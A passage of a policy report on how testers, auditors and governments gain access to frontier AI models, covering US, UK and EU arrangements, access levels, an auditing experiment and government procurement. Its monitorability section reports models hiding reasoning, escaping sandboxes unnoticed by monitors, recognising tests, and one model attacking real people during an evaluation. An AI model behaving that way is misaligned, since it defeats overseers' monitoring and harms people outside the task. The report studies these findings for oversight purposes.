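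The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disputes this. The centre, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it, and that these powers together amount to a licence. Its main evidence is the order of events. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch at the government's "request". The centre infers that OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government, and that every developer now faces the same implicit threat.

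OpenAI's motives are less certain. It was already working with the administration before the action against Anthropic, and it might have agreed to a short delay anyway. But it said openly that it would have preferred a full launch, and it waited for the government to approve one. At least for that model, the government controlled the release date in practice, regardless of the order's terms.

The centre accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but it objects to the lack of limits. For example, an administration could name only one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, without having to disclose it. The centre wants Congress to create an explicit, temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possible congressional override.

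For oversight, the present arrangement has some of the drawbacks of licensing without its main benefit, a legal right for testers to see a model. The government has shown its rules only to selected companies, and the order doesn't give developers the right to appeal decisions that a licensing law normally would. Informal pressure works best shortly before a launch, when the company wants something from the government, and gives officials much less leverage over a model that the company is content to use internally.

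The White House added more voluntary commitments on September 29, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that includes independent audits and protections against models accessing systems without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump has called it "morally binding". On October 15 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its October 15 meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

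### Britain's access and the "US first" request

UK AISI has no legal right to test a model either, and in September 2026 it lost early access to an important one. The White House, through Cairncross's office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026). A senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared models with allies, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".

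UK AISI's access to frontier models can vary by company. Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1, saying that access was at first limited to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access quickly. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed that his staff had not received the model, but said they had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

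The official's reason is understandable, because a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software endangers American networks until someone fixes those flaws, and every additional organisation with access could leak the model or its findings. But the same flaws exist in British hospitals and banks, which also need time to fix them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the same American reason for the request.

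Even under "US first", British testers can test a model before release if the American testers finish early. The executive order makes this difficult because its window runs right up to the release to partners. If the Americans use all 30 days and the British have to wait for them, the British can start no earlier than the day partners get the model. Testing at the same time, as the two institutes did in 2024, would avoid this wait.

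On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give Britain early access without defying the White House. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately replied when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Consistent with that report, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. British testers therefore missed one version of Anthropic's strongest model but had early access to a later one, and the British government had no legal power to prevent the interruption.

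### The European Commission's power to demand access

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require developers to let it evaluate their models. The Commission's AI Office normally begins by asking the developer for documents and other information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A warning from its scientific advisory panel can also lead to an evaluation.

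The Commission then sends the developer a request for access, which must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before sending a request, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. If the evaluation reveals a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

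This power lets the office investigate, but companies do not need its approval to release a model. Its legal basis is clearest once a model is on the European market. The office may know of a top-class model while it is still in development, but its power to demand access at that point depends on whether the Act covers a company's own use of a model, which is untested.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used the power. By early December 2026 it had held the power for only four months, and it says it prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues. A company that expects a formal demand may also offer access beforehand, so the power could work without being invoked. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this apart from the Commission not having sought access at all.

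### Voluntary and compulsory access compared

| Arrangement | When testing can start | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Before release, whenever the developer agrees | No legal penalty |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No penalty in the order |
| UK AISI's arrangements | Before release, whenever the developer agrees | No legal penalty |
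| EU AI Act, Article 92 | After a formal request; uncertain for models not yet on the market | A fine |

Voluntary access is usually faster than access the Commission demands. A developer that wants a test can set up accounts for the testers as soon as it has a working model. The Commission has to justify a demand and set a deadline, and it would normally have tried to get the information in other ways first. If the company then took weeks to comply, the model might already have a successor when the evaluation began. The threat of a fine could speed up a slow negotiation, but it would help most with a company that was already stalling.

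The EU has the strongest rights to deep access on paper, since its rules cover a model's weights and source code. American and British testers have no comparable right, but developers have already given them models with safeguards removed and non-public versions of their filters. Voluntary cooperation also brings help that is difficult to demand, such as an engineer explaining why a test gave a strange result. A company acting under compulsion can limit itself to handing over what is required. The usefulness of the Commission's wider rights will be hard to judge until it carries out a full evaluation.

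The main weakness of voluntary access is that it is unreliable. Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is the clearest example, because the interruption began with a request from a third party, the US government. If an American company had a legal duty to give the EU access, a similar request would force it to choose between offending the US government and risking a European fine. It could avoid that choice by not offering the model in Europe, so even a legal power depends partly on how much the developer wants to sell there.

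Some developers now favour mandatory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for laws that require government testing of the most advanced models before release, with governments setting the safety standards and building secure testing facilities. Microsoft has a commercial interest in such a rule, because other companies make the strongest models and would carry most of the burden. The proposal would still give testers a right to see a model before the public does, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. However, a rule that applied only before release would not give them a right to see a model like Model 2.

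## How much of a model outside testers can examine, and for how long

A legal right to test a model before its release would not by itself determine how much of the model testers can examine, or for how long. Two testers could both truthfully report that they had tested a model, even if one sent it prompts for three days and the other spent two months reading its training records and studying its internal workings.

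### Three parts of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides testing access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Testers' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, they have limited access to its internals. For example, they may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and change everything inside the model, including its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

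Deeper access lets testers find rare answers in far fewer tries. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 tries, testers with black-box access would need about 3,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Testers who can read the log-probabilities could find it with a single query.

Information covers the training data, the tools and settings the model will have when customers use it, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. This helps testers interpret their results. For example, if a model fails to answer a dangerous question, testers may be able to tell from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) whether it lacked the knowledge or was instructed to refuse.

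Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into levels and match each level to the EU Code of Practice. The Code requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and names three standards that could count as appropriate.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including raw reasoning, versions that don't refuse requests, and the option to switch off filters | System prompt, topics covered in training, how well the safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
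| AL2 | Grey-box, including log-probabilities and further training on testers' own data | Adds tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Adds the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities, and AL3 for step-changes or when the release decision depends on the results. They base this on their own interpretation of the Code, whose wording is open to disagreement. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

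In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered AL2 "clearly within reach" because developers had already provided most of what it requires, though for different models and to different testers. They found no case of outside evaluators using white-box methods on a closed frontier model, so AL3 was still hypothetical.

More of one aspect of access can sometimes make up for less of another. With log-probabilities, for example, testers need fewer samples for a reliable result, which helps when time is short. But extra documents help little if testers have no time to read them. Some faults require a particular kind of access to detect. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a specific input sets off, is very hard to find from outputs, even for testers who have the entire training dataset.

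### How long testers get

The Code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025 testers often got much less.

| Year | Testers and subject | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Outside evaluators, Claude Sonnet 4 | One week |
| 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week |
| 2025 | METR, GPT-5 | Three weeks |
| 2026 | US government, any covered frontier model | Up to 30 days |
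| 2026 | METR, inquiry into the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Six days |

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. This can leave questions unresolved. Apollo, for example, saw low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. To find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, evaluators have to build more realistic tests and compare the results, which is hard to do in less than a week.

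Longer testing windows can delay a release and take up developer staff time. The model may also change before testing ends. Claude Mythos Preview had about 30 business days between first internal use and limited release. A 20-day test would have had to start within the first two weeks, on an early version that Anthropic then retrained.

It is not clear that pre-release windows have grown since 2025. The 30 days in the June executive order are at most 22 business days, so a developer would have to grant almost the whole period to meet the Code's norm. The six-day inquiry concerned an incident, not a release. According to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also contributed a capabilities report to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, but the report's inclusion doesn't show how long METR had for its evaluation.

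At least a few testers have gained deeper access. METR read the unedited reasoning of four companies' internal models early in 2026, and in October Anthropic began to give some of METR's staff access similar to its own employees'. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, the kind of model access AL1 describes.

### An experiment on what auditors need

Companies resist giving auditors deeper access, so it matters whether more queries or more computing power can make up for limited access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits in which they controlled all three. A small neural network, called a probe, acted as the auditor and gave a verdict based on whatever the auditor could see of the model.

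The researchers varied how far into the model the probe could see, how many queries it had to learn from, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained. The number of parameters represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random starting points and measured how well the probes did on new cases. If a probe with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

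| | Estimating unfairness | Detecting manipulation | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
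| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What mattered most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the unfairness task, each classifier took five numbers describing a person and made a yes-or-no prediction. One of the numbers gave the person's group, 0 or 1. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

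The researchers penalised some classifiers for unfairness during training and rewarded others for it, to produce a wide range of gaps. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters. Making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

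In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's question about one input with the model's response to a different one. For example, if an auditor asked about an applicant whom a lender's model would reject, the lender could return the model's approval of a very similar applicant. The researchers made these swaps hard to spot by choosing the closest input that produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

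A probe's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the prediction averaged about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the average by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by a further 0.05. With full access, the average was still only about 0.69, though it includes probes that had very few queries. More queries improved AUROC up to about 100 per model.

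For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models and a public dataset of their true and false replies. Each model had answered whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

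Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer the auditor reached, counting inwards from the output. That layer added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More queries only partly made up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the AUROC.

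Full access also added more for Mistral (0.21) than for Gemma (0.08), whose lies were easier to spot from the text alone. Mistral was the only model for which deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for missing access. If regulators based an access rule on tests of one model, it could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

### How far the results carry over to frontier models

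The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a model under pressure from a harmful request chose a different answer from the one it normally gave, and the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, probably because they became too specialised in the kinds they were trained on.

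This result is probably the most relevant to frontier models, because their auditors don't know in advance what the models' lies would look like and have no large collection of labelled examples. White-box access would let an auditor build a lie detector, but would not show that the detector works on the lies that matter.

The reasons behind the other results should apply more widely than the numbers. With enough outputs, an auditor can measure a property of those outputs, such as the model's average treatment of two groups, whatever the model's size. A developer who controls every output can deceive an auditor who sees nothing else. But the small classifiers had five inputs and a few dozen artificial neurons, so the exact gain from each layer is unlikely to be the same in a model that writes software for hours.

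The finding that computing power matters little for detecting lies applies only to the size of the probe, a tiny network that read each transcript. An auditor who wants to know whether a frontier agent can break into a corporate network has to run that agent many times on long tasks, and the experiment did not include the computing power this takes. Goyal and colleagues present the three tasks as illustrations and note that their scores are lower bounds, since a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

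### Why outputs may reveal less than before

Testers with black-box access have relied heavily on models' written reasoning. A model that plans to cheat on a task will often write the plan down first, where a person or another AI model can read it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have been tracking how well this works in UK AISI's pre-release tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

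Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. UK AISI gave models maths problems and didn't let them show their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. If a model can do that much reasoning unseen, it could also work out a simple way around a safeguard without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

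Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so it has no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

In a third test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor could see the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of them overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

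OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by a team that included Pachocki, found that as models get better at predicting text, the goal of the first stage of training, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful answers, can make models better at controlling what they write. The paper describes both abilities as imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor.

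Testing is also harder because models increasingly suspect they are in a test. Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In a UK AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real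 people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model believes nothing is real.

These findings give testers less reason to conclude that a model that fails a test lacks the ability, or that one that behaves well would do the same elsewhere. But if a model breaks into a system during a test, testers know that it can do so, whatever it was thinking. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

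Looking inside a model can help testers because its suspicion that it is being tested may be visible in its activations even when the model doesn't write it down. Anthropic does this in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's readings of internal states linked suspicion of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. A tester with black-box access couldn't have produced that figure. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, which readers need in order to decide how far to trust the audit.

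### Why developers limit access, and possible answers

Charnock and colleagues list several risks for developers. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details such as a model's size and design, and might be able to reconstruct some of its weights with white-box access. A dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that never refuses requests. Honest evaluators could inadvertently leak weaknesses they find in a company's filters or pass on what they have learned to its rivals.

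Ordinary security measures can reduce these risks. Testers can work through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers, using accounts that expire automatically and log every action. They can read the most sensitive documents on site, as inspectors in other industries do. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, could let them analyse data without seeing it directly, though this is still slow for very large models. Charnock and colleagues think a leak is unlikely with such protections. They base this mainly on practice in other industries and research on open models, and it is not yet clear how well these measures protect a closed frontier model under white-box testing.

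Staff time is a harder limit to remove. Someone has to set up access, answer testers' questions and oversee security, and the people who know how are likely to be busy just before a release. Standard terms would save both sides from negotiating every arrangement, and a dedicated contact could handle questions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing evaluators in the developer's offices deals with several of these problems because the developer's secrets stay on site. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome this. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that outside experts replied with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements.

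Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The aim, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use almost the same internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

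If the arrangement lasts, METR will be able to follow a model from its first day of internal use, which would remove much of the delay for this one evaluator. But the access depends on Anthropic's consent and doesn't extend to regulators.

Control over publication also matters more when evaluators are embedded in a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures discussed included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from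 working inside two companies at once.

Watching evaluators may protect secrets, but it could also discourage employees from speaking to them frankly. Banning evaluators from working inside two companies would make comparisons harder, and there are few experienced evaluators. A deeper problem is that a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, how much computing power a company devotes to automated AI research is commercially sensitive, but also relevant to how fast its models might improve. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

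According to 春夏冬 and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Newer evaluators may have different terms. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving their reports. Readers of an audit therefore need to know which terms applied. They can judge a redaction more easily if the report marks where it is and the evaluator can state whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

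Some critics also doubt the independence of some evaluators because of their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider advanced AI a major danger (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

### Audit schemes and laws

The January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues proposes a more formal system, similar to the audit of company accounts. Private auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and would cover internal models and decision-making as well as released products. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an audience can be in an audit's conclusions:

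- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly judge only a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and looks at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

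Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, records and staff, with more access for higher levels of assurance. The full report would go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait for a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

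They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. That is a problem for laws that require audits at fixed intervals. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A yearly audit is better suited to things that change more slowly, such as whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

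Goyal and colleagues note that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also introduce audit requirements for frontier developers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that its sponsors introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, and that OpenAI supports it. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have meanwhile discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could set standard terms for access faster than Congress, but the companies it tested would presumably have a large say in those terms.

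### The AI models auditors use themselves

Auditors need AI models for their analysis too, because nobody can read millions of lines of agent logs by hand. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. Little is public about which models private auditors use for this work. METR's team at Anthropic can use the company's internal tools, so it may be able to analyse Anthropic's records with Anthropic's models.

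Using the developer's own models would give the audit team much stronger tools than it could buy, but the audit would then depend partly on the model being audited or a closely related one. If that model had a hidden fault, it might overlook or conceal the same fault in the logs. The team would also lose the tools if it lost its access. A rival company's model would avoid this dependence, but few developers would let an auditor share their secrets with a competitor's service. An auditor could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, but that model would be several months behind the newest models it was used to study.

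## Procurement, security authorisation and staff clearances

METR's team at Anthropic can use the company's own models, but most officials who want a frontier model for their daily work have to wait for its release and then buy it. A US federal agency first needs a contract with the supplier. The cloud service that runs the model needs a security authorisation, and the agency has to approve the service for its staff. For classified work, someone also has to install the model on a classified network, and everyone who uses it there needs a security clearance.

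Procurement, security authorisation and staff clearances take anywhere from a day to most of a year. The slowest steps apply to a service or a person, so nobody has to repeat them for each new model. An agency with an authorised service and cleared staff can therefore get a new model very quickly, but an agency or auditor with neither may wait while several generations of models are released.

### Buying a model

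According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the federal budget process starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies have to guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost before they can pay for it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has taken over some of this work. Through its OneGov programme, which began in April 2025, it negotiates terms with suppliers for the whole government. The early AI deals offered temporary discounts so that agencies could try products before committing to a long acquisition. The latest deal with OpenAI runs for 27 months from October 1, 2026. According to GSA, it halves the price of using ChatGPT models and has no platform fee or minimum order, so an agency could pay to use a model for a single investigation.

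State and local governments, including the offices in California and New York that receive developers' safety reports, can buy on the same terms. OpenAI has also promised to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, a model for people who defend computer networks, and to provide training and charge half the commercial price.

Agencies may still make little use of the models even when they are easier to buy. Brookings found that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, but large agencies averaged 211 each and small ones five. Of the uses whose status agencies gave, nearly 60 percent were pilots or at an earlier stage. Brookings warns that a pilot that starts today may be obsolete before the agency can extend it to everyone.

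### FedRAMP and its faster route for AI

FedRAMP is GSA's security check on cloud services. A supplier submits its evidence once, and each agency can use the results in its own authorisation decision. Most office work with sensitive but unclassified information requires FedRAMP's Moderate level.

In mid-2024, authorisation took more than a year on average. GSA (2025) had cut this to about five weeks by August 2025, and in September FedRAMP (2025) reported that its final review took less than 30 days. An earlier update from FedRAMP (2025) describes the five weeks as the typical review time for services in its queue, so it probably excludes the time a supplier spends preparing its evidence.

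FedRAMP sped up partly by moving nearly its whole staff onto the backlog. It also created a new route, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with security measurements that software can check both for approval and afterwards. In August 2025, GSA gave priority on this route to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers (GSA, 2025). To qualify, a service must be a business-grade product that agencies want and GSA already lists for purchase, and its supplier must be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

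OpenAI obtained its 20x Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27, 2026, eight months after GSA announced the priority route. It isn't clear when OpenAI entered the process. According to OpenAI (2026), the authorised service already included GPT-5.5, then one of the company's most powerful models. Each agency still had to decide for itself whether to use the service.

### GPT-5.6 and some slower arrivals

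GPT-5.6 reached federal customers much faster because OpenAI could add it to a service that FedRAMP had already authorised. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, 2026, and says federal customers got it one day later. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services, which had bought OpenAI's products through OneGov, got it in late July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. News of the federal rollout came out only in early August, which made the delay look longer than it was.

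For an agency that is already a customer, most of the delay may now come before the public release. The White House had previewed GPT-5.6 by June 12, so OpenAI had a working version at least 27 days before the launch. Federal customers got access one day after the launch, and health department staff got it after two or three weeks.

The US military took longer to add new suppliers to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. The platform launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) quoted the Pentagon as saying that generative AI had reached all its desktops. Some staff feared a cyberattack until they saw a memo from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, telling them to use the platform every day. In January 2026 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add xAI's Grok, but according to Fortune (2026),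 Grok and ChatGPT did not arrive until August 31.

| Model and users | Starting point | Available | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise | Public release, July 9, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | One day |
| GPT-5.6, health department staff | Public release, July 9, 2026 | Late July 2026 | Two to three weeks |
| Grok, users of GenAI.mil | Pentagon announcement, January 2026 | August 31, 2026 | At least seven months |
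| Models from eight companies, classified military networks | Agreements, May 1, 2026 | Not public | Unknown |

The Pentagon's own target is much shorter. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for "AI model parity", which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains as deploying suppliers' latest models within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) adds that the ability to do this is to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. GPT-5.6 users on GenAI.mil would have needed access by August 8 to meet the target, but ChatGPT did not reach the platform until August 31, whichever version was added.

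Classified networks add another step. They are cut off from the public internet, so a supplier has to get each new model installed inside the network. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, 2026). The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026), it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

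Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks inside Maven, a set of military tools from Palantir, according to Breaking Defense (2026), when the administration tried to ban Anthropic from government work. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the classified system, where people used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Even so, replacing it could take months because engineers would have to rebuild the connections around it. An agency moving to a newer model could face some of the same work, though an update from the same supplier should be easier.

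### The order to close the gap with the public

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026, amid a growing view in the White House that the security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Section 4(a) gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence branches 120 days to revise how they buy AI so that they could quickly take on the most advanced models from several suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) describes the aim as "closing the capability gap" between what the public can use and what the national security workforce can use.

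The deadline was October 3, but as of early December there appears to be no public account of what the agencies changed. They may have revised their processes without announcing it, since much of their purchasing is secret. The visible improvements don't show whether they did, because ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil a month before the deadline, and the October deal with OpenAI came from GSA, which Section 4(a) does not address.

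Other provisions of the memorandum could shorten the wait. The agencies had the same 120 days to start exchanges for sharing AI models and data across classified networks, which could spare each agency from building its own version of a tool. They also had to create a training curriculum and standard methods for testing AI.

But the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, and to prevent suppliers from switching off systems the military depends on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as an attempt to compel AI companies to comply with the administration's policies. If the company with the strongest model refuses to comply, agencies could fall further behind the public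 in the AI they can use.

Section 4(a) compares agencies' access to models with the public's, not with developers'. If it worked perfectly, every intelligence analyst would get a new model on the day of its public release, when the developer's staff might already have used it for weeks or months. The Pentagon's 30-day target has the same limitation, and neither policy would give officials an unreleased model like Model 2.

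The section also leaves out most of the bodies that oversee AI companies. It covers the military and the intelligence agencies, but not the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. CAISI might fit the memorandum's general definition of the "national security enterprise", which includes agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role", but the order to revise procurement names specific officials, and the Commerce Secretary isn't one of them. The section does nothing for the states or for civilian regulators with no national security role.

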